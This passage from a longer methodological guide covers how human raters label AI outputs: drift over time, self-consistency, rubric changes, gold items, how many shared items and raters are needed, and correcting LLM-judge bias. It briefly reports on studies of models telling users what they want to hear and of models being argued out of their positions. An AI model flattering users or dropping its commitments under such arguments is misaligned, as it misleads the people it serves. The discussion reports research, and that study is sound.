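The disagreements fit that explanation fairly well. Pairs of raters disagreed most often over negative versus neutral (1,448 cases), followed by positive versus neutral (420). Students who clicked at random would have produced many more disagreements involving the two rare labels. It is unclear whether raters confused negative and neutral more often over time, because the paper reports in one place that this confusion intensified and in another that it was stable while other kinds grew.

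The largest differences appeared when the researchers grouped tweets by the time between the first student's label and the last student's.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

### Does delay cause disagreement?

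Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that delay was the main predictor of agreement. They recommend that all raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, and expect that the same tweets would get much higher agreement on a better schedule. Their data can't establish that a better schedule would have this effect, because delay grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Anything else that got worse over those ten weeks would produce the same pattern.

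Academic pressure on the students may have caused both the delay and the disagreement. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. The researchers argue that this pressure led the students to spread out their work, and it could just as easily have made them less careful.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that delay doesn't fully explain the fall in agreement. Kappa was about 0.62 in the last three batches and 0.65 across all tweets with delays of more than a day. If nearly all the tweets in the last three batches had delays that long, the earlier tweets with such delays must have had a kappa of about 0.7. Agreement would then have been higher early in the project even among tweets with long delays. But "more than a day" covers both two days and three weeks, so longer delays could still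 explain part of the difference.

The near-perfect agreement within a minute needs a separate explanation. Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the delay exceeds a minute, then stays there whether the delay is half an hour or half a day. Changing standards don't explain this drop, because people's standards wouldn't shift that much in a minute and then stay the same for half a day.

The timing is odd for students who, according to the paper, worked independently and at different times. If the time per tweet varied by about ten seconds, two people who started together and never waited for each other would typically be a minute apart after only 18 tweets. Yet all three students were within a minute of one another on 901 tweets. They may have worked in shared sessions and kept pace deliberately. The software hid their labels from one another, but students in the same room could still have discussed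 them. If they did confer, the 0.98 doesn't measure independent agreement and isn't a suitable target.

Delay can't change a label by itself. Two raters with fixed standards would agree as well a month apart as a minute apart. Let s_A(t) be how bad a reply must be at time t before rater A calls it unsafe, and s_B(t) the same for rater B. If they label a reply at times t_A and t_B, the gap between their standards is

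s_A(t_A) − s_B(t_B)

If both raters become stricter at the same steady rate, the gap between their ratings of an item grows with the delay between those ratings, and a common labelling window would remove that growth. If their standards drift in different directions, the gap grows with the time since training, even with a common window. The raters would then need to discuss cases or retrain.

The Setswana timestamps could help distinguish between these explanations. An analyst could exclude the tweets labelled within a minute and compare short and long delays in each batch, controlling for how far into a session each student was. Shared drift would be more plausible if agreement still fell as the delay grew, while fatigue, academic pressure or separate drift would be more plausible if agreement fell only from batch to batch.

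Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment that randomly assigns each item to be labelled by two raters either on the same day or two weeks apart. They could run it both early and late in a project and keep the raters from conferring. About 180 items per condition would give a good chance of detecting a fall in raw agreement from 84% to 72%, the size of the drop in the Setswana data. To check whether the last batch was harder, they could mix tweets from the first and last batches and have new raters label them in one sitting.

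### When everyone becomes stricter together

There is good evidence of shared drift in judgements of AI outputs. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors write a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one, call a tie or mark both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%.

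The rise was about as steep, at 1.90 points a month, among visitors whose votes spanned at least a month. (The site's records identify visitors by network address, so some "visitors" may be several people.) Newcomers' first votes also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. Fatigue can't explain that part, because newcomers had only just begun the task. The researchers suggest that people had got used to better models and expected more.

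Visitors wrote their own prompts, and a shift toward harder prompts could produce the same trend. Controlling for the language, length, subject and difficulty of the prompts reduced the estimate only to 1.57 points, but the dataset didn't include the prompts themselves, so the controls could have missed some change in what people asked. The voters were also volunteers without a rubric, and contractors with written definitions may drift less.

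Comparisons between replies were much more stable over time. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair won about the same share of votes with a winner at the end of the period as at the start, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. This supports asking raters to compare replies in projects that will run for many months, even though Dsouza and Kovatchev found comparisons no more consistent between raters than scores.

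Agreement figures may not reveal a shift that all the raters share, as can happen when unsafe replies become rare. The shift is even harder to see when the raters all label during the same period. To detect it, a team needs items whose quality stays fixed. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly shift from votes on pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average trend for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

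A smaller project can do something similar by repeating a single item, though the result will be noisy. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included the same human-written idea. The second set of AI ideas scored higher than the first, but scores for the unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 10. Subtracting that rise eliminated the AI ideas' apparent improvement.

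The rise may have been chance, since its 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. Individual researchers' scores for the unchanged idea typically moved a couple of points up or down. Having each researcher rescore several unchanged ideas would have made the correction much more reliable.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Giving raters the same item again also shows how consistent each one is. Few researchers in language technology check this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported intra-rater agreement, over half of them about machine translation.

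Researchers had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks were to spot offensive language, judge sentiment, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and decide whether a word such as "it" refers to anything. On average, the crowdworkers gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, and even the most consistent person did so in only 81.5%. The researchers chose these texts because earlier raters had disagreed on them, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary items.

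In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. Many of the newer papers had probably been written with AI. Each researcher's items included 80 hidden repeats, which are items that reappear later without the rater being told. One researcher gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80, and the other for 67.

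Hidden repeats of AI replies have given similar results over a much shorter time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how alike two replies were on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the replies in the opposite order. The raters repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and were never off by more than one point. Two different raters were more than one point apart on about a fifth of pairs. The job took about an hour, so these repeats measure momentary indecision and provide little evidence about drift.

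A rater's inconsistency limits how well anyone else can agree with them. Suppose that rater A would call a certain reply unsafe with probability p each time, and rater B with probability q. A repeats the same label with probability p² + (1 − p)², and likewise for B. The two agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which works out as

agreement between A and B = average of their self-agreement − (p − q)²

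If two raters would each call a borderline reply unsafe 70% of the time, each agrees with their own earlier label 58% of the time, and they agree with each other equally often. Any lasting difference between them lowers their agreement with each other. Averaged over many items, two raters therefore can't agree with each other more than they agree with themselves, unless they influence each other or their mistakes coincide for some other reason.

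This makes it possible to separate differences between raters from each rater's own inconsistency. In the four crowdworker tasks, raters disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with themselves 25.8% of the time, so about three-quarters of the disagreement would have remained even if all raters had shared the same tendencies.

| Labels | Same rater, twice | Two raters | Share of disagreement due to inconsistency |
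|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Whether a word refers to anything | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| Annoying uses of "rather than" | 80% | 73.6% | 76% |

(The first four rows are from Abercrombie and colleagues and the last is from Zamaraeva and colleagues. The shares in the final column are calculated from the other two.)

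These shares are approximate because raters who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, and raters who drift between the two sittings look less consistent. Still, when two raters disagree on a quarter of items, much of the disagreement may come from items on which neither has a settled view, rather than from a difference in their views. Averaging more labels would help with those items.

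A rater can be perfectly self-consistent and still misunderstand the rubric. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three raters who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative, one as emotionally supportive and one as actionable. Each could give the same answers every time and still disagree with the other two. Repeated items would never reveal these different interpretations, but asking the raters to explain a few disputed labels probably would.

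Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that measuring raters' agreement both with each other and with their own earlier labels would show why they disagree. If raters are consistent with themselves but differ from each other, they may hold different opinions. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. Their own test didn't support this. Two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories didn't match the agreement figures. The experts' agreement with each other was also low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

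### When the rubric changes midway

Some drift happens because raters learn what the outputs are like as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes this as "criteria drift" in a study of nine software practitioners, who graded GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entries were proper nouns.

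One participant admitted marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. That person's intra-rater agreement would have looked high, even though the labels no longer matched their opinion.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and ordinary users also changed their criteria after reading outputs, often adding points about formatting and readability. It raises the question of whether they had learned something general about quality or were reacting to those particular outputs. The difference matters when writing a rubric, because a rule added in response to one model's odd habit may be useless for the next model.

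The practitioners in the 2024 study set their own standards, while contractors usually follow a rubric written by someone else. But the people who write that rubric go through the same process and then send out a revision. A contractor on Project Lily complained about rules changing in this way.

Revising the rubric lowers agreement most when raters are at different points in the backlog. Suppose two people work through the same list in the same order, and the rubric changes when one has finished 80% of it and the other 40%. They will label 40% of the items under different versions. If they agree 85% of the time under the same version and 70% of the time under different ones, their overall agreement will be 79%. An analyst might easily blame fatigue or delay for the lower figure.

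Organisations can revise the rubric less often by having its authors label a varied sample before the main work begins. One practitioner thought everyone should look at 20 outputs first. When a revision is unavoidable, the software should store the rubric version with each label, and raters should relabel the old items that the new rule affects. A keyword search may find some of these items but will miss others, so the team should also relabel a random sample of old items.

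The team should compare the results with how often raters change their labels on a second look when the rules stay the same. If that rate is normally 20%, and raters change 24% of their labels in the random sample, the new rule probably accounts for only a few percentage points. If they change 40%, the old labels reflect a different standard, and the team should redo them or keep them out of the dataset.

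### Checking for drift as the work goes on

The simplest precaution is to shuffle the whole backlog before dividing it into batches. Each batch is then a random sample, so harder items arriving later can't explain a steady fall in agreement. If new items keep coming in, as they do from a live chatbot, the team can mix some old ones into every batch.

Small batches also limit the delay between raters. Giving each rater a separate random order keeps order effects from becoming a shared bias, but if that order covers the entire backlog, two raters may reach the same item weeks apart. Shuffling each small batch separately for each rater, and opening the next batch only when everyone has finished, keeps both the shared bias and the delay small. A 48-hour window is ample for 500 tweets, which take about an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Work like GDPval's, where one comparison takes over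 an hour, would need much smaller batches or a longer window.

Raters must still label independently within the window. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest online sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets in real time. These may be good for training raters, but if people can discuss the items, their agreement is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are.

Teams should calculate agreement for every batch, as the Setswana researchers recommend. All three of their raters labelled the same 500 tweets in each batch, so the fall in agreement from 0.82 to 0.64 was far too large to be chance. Most projects have fewer shared items, so a drop of a few points in one week may be chance.

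Repeating items without telling raters can show whether each rater's judgments are changing. The software should choose the items at random, give them new identifiers, and wait long enough for the rater to forget them. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which raters became less consistent as the interval grew, one over minutes to days and the other over a week to a month. Repeats within a day mostly measure indecision, while repeats after several weeks also measure drift, so using both helps to distinguish the two.

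The direction of the changes is as useful as their number. Suppose a rater relabels 80 items and changes 19 labels. If ten go from safe to unsafe and nine from unsafe to safe, the rater is inconsistent but hasn't become stricter. The rater almost certainly has become stricter if 16 go from safe to unsafe and only three the other way. With only 50 repeats and 80% self-agreement, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so comparing raters takes months of repeats.

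The Setswana researchers recommend relabelling a small fixed set of training items at the start of each batch. Drawing different items each time and scattering them through the batch would be better. Raters have already discussed the training items and may remember the agreed answers, and they can easily recognise a test that always comes first.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also checked for drift in how often each person used the "annoying" label. One of the two labellers applied it to 5.6% of uses in 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, but the rate was flat within each batch. The team labelled the batches on different days and analysed the first before labelling the second. Something may have changed between sessions, though the difference is only about two standard errors.

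The Setswana paper suggests an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8, but no single threshold suits every project. If 95% of replies are safe, even a careful rater will average more than ten identical labels in a row. The software can instead shuffle each rater's own labels many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. Long runs are a reason to review a rater's work, but they shouldn't be used to dock the rater's pay.

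Monitoring LLM judges also depends on the condition of the human raters. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which at least three people label about 300 AI-written explanations. The judge passes if its score against the majority label is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This lowers the pass mark in a difficult week, but also when raters are tired. If three people match the majority 95%, 93% and 91% of the time, the judge needs 89% to pass. If fatigue lowers the second and third rates to 85% and 75%, the judge needs only 65%.

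Outsiders can rarely run these checks on a published dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They have no direct evidence of this, and note that preference datasets usually leave out workload, breaks and time on task, and don't always identify the rater. Releasing an anonymous rater number, a timestamp and the rubric version with each label would take an organisation little effort, and would let others look for the kind of decline the Setswana team found.

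## Shared items: how much work to label more than once

A team can measure agreement between raters only on shared items, meaning those that more than one person labels. Labelling an item again takes about as much work as labelling a new one, so repetition means covering fewer items. How much repetition is worthwhile depends on what the team wants from the extra labels.

### Four uses for a second label

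Organisations share items between raters for four purposes. To estimate agreement, raters must label a representative set of items without conferring. In training, everyone labels the same items and then discusses the differences, as the three students did with 65 Setswana tweets. To test raters, an organisation mixes gold items into their work. To improve the final labels, it combines several people's labels by voting, averaging or adjudication.

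One set of items often can't serve all four purposes. Raters who have discussed the training items will agree about them more than about new ones. Gold items tend to have unusually clear answers, so raters also agree about them more than about typical items. An organisation can also measure agreement using the labels it collects to improve the final label, if the raters worked independently and the software saved their answers before anyone settled the disputes.

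*CheckerBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write programs that find faults in code, had three people each label the same 600 items yes or no. They were unanimous on all but 57. Most of the third labels were unnecessary for finding the majority, because a third person can't overturn two who agree. The first two raters would be expected to disagree on two-thirds of the 57 split items, so about 38 items would have needed a third label. That would take about 1,238 labels instead of 1,800 and give the same majorities. Agreement would then have to be measured from the first two raters alone, since the third would have seen only disputed items.

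### When raters know which items are shared

Raters who know that someone will compare their answers may read more carefully, look things up or ask each other. Suppose two raters each label 85% of ordinary yes/no items correctly, but 95% of the items they know to be shared. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of the shared items, but would agree on only 74.5% of the ordinary ones if both labelled them.

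Gold items can mislead when raters can recognise them. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) is about ratings of compressed video, not AI outputs. The researchers gave a diagnostic test to 26 people whose earlier work had looked suspicious. Their answers followed a pattern, apparently because the video files' metadata revealed the expected answers. The researchers made new gold items without this clue.

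Among people who passed the old gold items, the average rating of lightly compressed video was 1.92 points below the reference. Among those who passed the new ones, it was 0.09 below, which fits the theory that viewers can't see compression that light. Some of the change may have come from using different participants, but 38.8% of submissions also failed the new gold items. The people who passed them went on to pass a further hidden set of gold items 97.5% of the time.

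Showing raters which items are gold can still help teach them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, had crowdworkers draw boxes around faces in photographs. The researchers tested higher pay for crowded pictures, bonuses, two ways of dividing the work, and visible gold items that told people how accurate they were. Only the visible gold items improved quality. A later version, which added warnings and bonuses, raised accuracy by about 7% over the original task.

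An organisation can use visible gold items to train raters and hidden ones to measure their accuracy, though feedback can also change how readily raters use a rare label. To estimate agreement, it can tell raters that some items are shared without saying which. Shared items should look like the others and appear at random points in the queue.

### Choosing and scoring gold items

Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a system for checking three people who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique and extract facts from them. Each batch of 30 calls includes three hidden gold calls that doctors or other trusted people have already done. Khan considered giving every call to all three raters and measuring agreement, but rejected the idea partly because it would triple the work. Three people could also mishear a word the same way, and agreement statistics fit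 free text badly.

The software freezes a copy of each gold answer when the call enters a batch, so later edits don't change scores raters have already received. This is fair to raters if the edit only improves the wording, but if the original answer was wrong, the organisation should correct the score.

Three gold items give little information about a rater's accuracy on one batch. For yes/no labels, a rater who is right 90% of the time would get all three right 73% of the time, and a rater who is right only 70% of the time would do so 34% of the time. Khan's system sensibly keeps a running average. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as guessing prices, that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. Someone who labels 900 items would get 30 gold items under this rule and 90 under Khan's. For a rater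 who is right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 30 gold items and about 6 with 90.

Gold items are harder to find for preferences, because careful people can prefer different replies. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who pays attention with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of attentive people prefer reply A, the rater picks A with probability

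θ × p + (1 − θ) / 2

If 95% of attentive people prefer A, a fully attentive rater picks it 95% of the time and a half-attentive one 72.5% of the time. If only 60% prefer A, the figures are 60% and 55%, which are hard to tell apart. Measuring the half-attentive rater's attentiveness (θ) equally precisely would take about 25 times as many items with a 60% preference as items with a 95% preference.

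Liu and colleagues recommend gold items that have near-certain answers and the same format as ordinary items. They used a reward model to help find such items among human preference data. In their experiments with paid workers, these items were better indicators of workers' behaviour than instructed checks, such as a question that tells the worker to choose a particular answer.

Gold items with near-certain answers mostly test attention. A rater can pass all of them and still judge close comparisons badly, so a 95% score on gold items doesn't mean 95% accuracy on the rest of the queue. The organisation also needs a steady supply of new gold items, because raters notice and report the ones that keep coming back from a small pool.

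### How many shared items are enough

Agreement on a sample of items varies by chance. When the labels are roughly balanced, the standard error of kappa on n shared items is about

√(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that two raters agree on 80% of items and use "yes" and "no" equally often, so that kappa is 0.6. On 30 shared items, the standard error is 0.073 / 0.5, or about 0.146. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.31 to 0.89. On the Landis and Koch scale, that runs from "fair" to "almost perfect".

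Far more shared items are needed when a label is rare. The table compares the balanced case with the batch of mostly safe replies described earlier, in which two raters agreed on 90% of replies but kappa was only 0.23. The table's last column uses a longer formula that also allows for error in the estimate of chance agreement.

| Shared items | Balanced labels, kappa 0.60 | Mostly safe replies, kappa 0.23 |
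|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.89 | Too few unsafe replies to estimate |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.76 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.51 to 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.13 to 0.33 |

A team would need about 250 shared items to estimate kappa to within 0.1 in the balanced case, and about 1,050 in the mostly safe one. Precision depends on the number of shared items rather than the percentage of the dataset they make up, so sharing 10% is ample for a balanced dataset of 10,000 items but nearly useless for one of 300.

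Items from the same source also carry less information than the same number of independent items. For example, one ambiguous request may divide raters on every turn of a conversation. If r is the correlation between items from the same conversation in whether raters agree, then n items in groups of m are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, 300 turns from ten conversations are worth about 77 independent items, and the interval in the balanced case widens to about 0.42 to 0.78. *From Judgments to Issues* accounts for this correlation in the intervals for its accuracy scores by resampling whole court judgments, with everything extracted from them, and the same method works for kappa.

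In published studies, raters often share few items. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how far Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 236 labels from five raters on 73 replies. Kappa was 0.54 for the two main raters, who shared 50 items, and 0.31 across all five raters on the items they had all labelled. Another pair shared only 18 items, and their kappa is uninformative because one of them gave all 18 the same label. An earlier version of the paper reported a kappa of 0.71 for three of the raters and presented it as confirmation that the concept was well defined.

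Pooling shared items from several pairs of raters gives a more precise estimate of agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, divided six raters into three pairs and had both raters in each pair label the same 30 replies, with a different set for each pair. Across all 90 replies, raw agreement was 88.9% and kappa was 0.76 (rough interval 0.62 to 0.90). The study's LLM judge had a kappa of 0.71 with the raters, but 90 replies are too few to tell whether it agrees with people less than they agree with one another.

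### A test with 30 shared items

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether philosophical arguments could make language models abandon their positions. One argument was that a model has no lasting self and so need not keep its earlier commitments. An LLM judge marked whether each model held its position, partly gave way or fully gave way. To check the judge, the researchers collected human labels for 152 items, including 30 that two people labelled.

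The two people agreed on 21 of the 30 items when the three labels were reduced to "held" and "gave way", for a kappa of 0.395 (rough interval 0.06 to 0.73). One more match would have raised kappa to about 0.46.

On the same 30 items, the judge's kappas with the people were 0.405 to 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that most of the error came from ambiguity near the boundary between labels, not from a systematic failure of the judge. Ambiguity is plausible, because only two of the human disagreements were between "held" and "fully gave way". But a difference of one item could account for nearly all of the gap between the human and judge figures, so the overlap is too small to show whether the judge does as well as a person. Having a second person label all 152 items would have required another 122 labels and narrowed the interval to about 0.15 either way.

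Similar kappas also don't rule out a systematic fault. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two people and an LLM judge checked 741 facts in an evaluation of AI-written meeting summaries. When the two people agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient 84 times and too strict only nine times. A team needs many shared items to see such a pattern, because it has to set aside those on which the people disagree.

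### More items or more raters per item

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 labels. It can label 1,000 replies once each or 200 replies five times each. If N is the number of items and K the number of raters per item, the variance of the model's average score is

q / N + e / (N × K)

where q is the variance in quality between replies and e is the variance of the noise in individual ratings. The budget fixes N × K, so the noise term is the same for both plans, and only covering more replies reduces the first term. If q and e are both 1, the standard error of the average is 0.045 with 1,000 replies and 0.077 with 200.

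Labelling 200 replies five times each gives much more accurate labels than labelling 1,000 replies once. If each rater is right 85% of the time and makes independent mistakes on yes/no items, the majority of five is right 97% of the time. Five labels per item are therefore a good choice for gold items or for a small test set that developers will reuse. Labelling every reply only once also provides no estimate of agreement. A compromise is to label 800 replies once and another 100 twice, which uses the same budget and still covers 900 replies.

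Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared single and repeated rating of machine translations. Professional translators at Google had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three people rating each translation. The researchers drew simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. For the same number of ratings, rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They caution that the result might differ with less expert raters or other kinds of task.

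In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) of Google Research say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. They recommend more items for testing whether a model matches the majority opinion, and more raters per item for testing whether it matches the full range of opinion. With the right balance, they say, about 1,000 labels can be enough.

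The recommendations come from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). Each simulation compares two imaginary models. Model A answers in the same proportions as people do, and model B adds random noise. The researchers varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 labels and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could tell the models apart. These are some of the results for one level of noise.

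| Data | Matching the majority: labels | Raters per item | Matching the full spread: labels | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Offensive texts from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

The results for majorities fit Riley and colleagues' advice. The results for the full spread are harder to apply, because 500 labels at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations, which is too few to show a developer how a chatbot behaves in general, however many people read them. The simulator also gives each model as many answers per item as there are human raters, so part of the benefit of a higher K comes from having more data on the models. When the goal was the narrowest confidence intervals instead of the lowest p-values, the best number of raters for the full spread was between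 one and ten.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that the measure matters. They simulated numerical ratings and compared each model's average answer with the average human answer. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to detect a difference in the models' average error. When they counted only which model came closer on each item, extra items helped more than extra ratings.

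All these simulations of raters per item treat every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, a contractor labels hundreds of items and brings the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by resampling whole raters with all their labels. This was possible for the chatbot conversations because the same 123 people had rated all 350.

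The models were harder to tell apart when the researchers tracked which rater gave each label. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for matching the majority rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With less noise in model B, 25,000 labels were enough when the researchers ignored who gave them, but 50,000 weren't enough when they tracked the raters. For the social media comments, which the same people had labelled in batches of 20, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

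A rater's habits don't average out as that rater labels more items. Suppose five people share the 1,000 replies in the example above, and the variance in their severity is 0.1. This adds 0.1 / 5, or 0.02, to the variance of the average score, ten times as much as the two other terms together. The standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.148. Recruiting more people would reduce this error, even with one label per reply. A comparison between two models is affected less if the same people rate both. In either case, the correction requires an anonymous identifier for each rater.

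### Which items to share

A random sample is the simplest choice for estimating agreement because, on average, it has the same mix of easy and hard items as the whole batch. But it may include very few examples of a rare label.

Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and draws a set number from each, which makes it less likely to miss rare cases. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* used 30 groups for its 741 facts and took every fact from groups too small to supply the set number. In one collection of meetings, the judge had marked only 12 facts as unsupported, and a simple random sample might have missed nearly all of them.

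If the team samples hard replies at a higher rate than easy ones, it must weight the results to describe the whole batch. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies are easy, with 95% agreement, and 200 are hard, with 60% agreement. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. A sample of 50 easy and 50 hard replies would show 77.5% unless the team weights each group's agreement by its share of the batch. For kappa, the team should weight the table of label counts in the same way before calculating the coefficient.

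Sending a second rater only the items that already look doubtful, such as those on which the first rater and an LLM judge disagree, is a good way to find mistakes, but it badly distorts the agreement estimate. Suppose two raters and a judge are each right on 85% of yes/no items and make independent mistakes. The first rater and the judge disagree on 25.5% of items. The first rater is right on half of these, and the second rater agrees with the first 85% of the time. On the other half, the first rater is wrong, and the second agrees only 15% of the time. The two raters therefore agree on 50% of the items they share, for a kappa of 0 if the labels are balanced. If both labelled the whole batch, they would agree on 74.5%, for a kappa of 0.49.

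Weighting can't fix this if the second rater sees only disputed items, because the team knows nothing about agreement on the others. The team can fix it by sharing some undisputed items too and weighting each group by its share of the batch. A batch of 1,000 would have about 255 disputed items and 745 undisputed ones, and the two raters would agree on 50% of the disputed items and 82.9% of the undisputed ones. If the team shares 150 of each, the simple average is 66%, but the weighted average is 0.255 × 50% + 0.745 × 82.9%, or 74.5%. In this example, the weighted estimate is no more precise than one from 300 random items, but the second rater catches more of the first one's mistakes.

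### Using LLM ratings to stretch human ones

LLM ratings are cheap enough to collect for every item, but they can be biased. A random sample of human labels can measure that bias and correct for it, a method called prediction-powered inference. For an average, the estimate is

average LLM rating on all items + average of (human − LLM) on the sampled items

Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 2,000 replies. On a random sample of 100, it passes 78 and people pass 70. The judge is 8 percentage points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected pass rate is 72%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to search rankings. The corrected estimate is unbiased however biased the judge is, and more LLM ratings reduce its variance.

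Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human labels such a study needs. Let n* be the number that would be enough without an LLM, N the number of items that the LLM rates, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the LLM's ratings can predict. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human labels:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

A study that would need 200 human labels on their own needs only 65 if the LLM also rates 2,000 items and R² is 0.7. More LLM ratings would hardly help, because the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − R²) human labels, which is 60 here.

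An R² of 0.7 requires a correlation of about 0.84 between the predictions and the human ratings. Narayanan found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 between an LLM judge and experts who scored summaries. With correlations in that range, the same study would need 131 to 167 human labels, which is a useful saving but much less than two-thirds. A team also has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, the study will have too few human labels.

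Kim also considers having people label more of the items on which the LLM is less reliable. In one example, the LLM rates 500 items from each of two groups, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best plan uses 94 human labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the gain is small. But a bad plan can double the number of labels needed. Taking 150 from the first group and 45 from the second gives about the same precision as the best plan.

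When some items are more likely to be selected than others, the correction must weight each human label by one divided by its item's chance of selection. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does this while adjusting the sample as labels arrive. Its method starts with a random set, predicts which demographic groups' answers the LLM gets most wrong, and collects more labels from people in those groups. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses similar weights to rank models from human comparisons, and relies less on the judge where the judge's predictions don't improve precision.

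These methods are safer than counting the LLM as another rater. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared how well LLMs and human judges found faulty items in grammar tests, which were not AI outputs. On one test, the LLMs agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 94% to 95% of items, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. This agreement was high mostly because few items were faulty. The LLMs found only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person found 47%.

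Even a well-designed correction applies only to the overall estimate. In the example with 2,000 replies, the corrected pass rate is a fair estimate, but 1,900 of the replies still have only the judge's label. A developer who trains a model on those labels will also train it on the judge's leniency.

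## Deciding which rater labels which output

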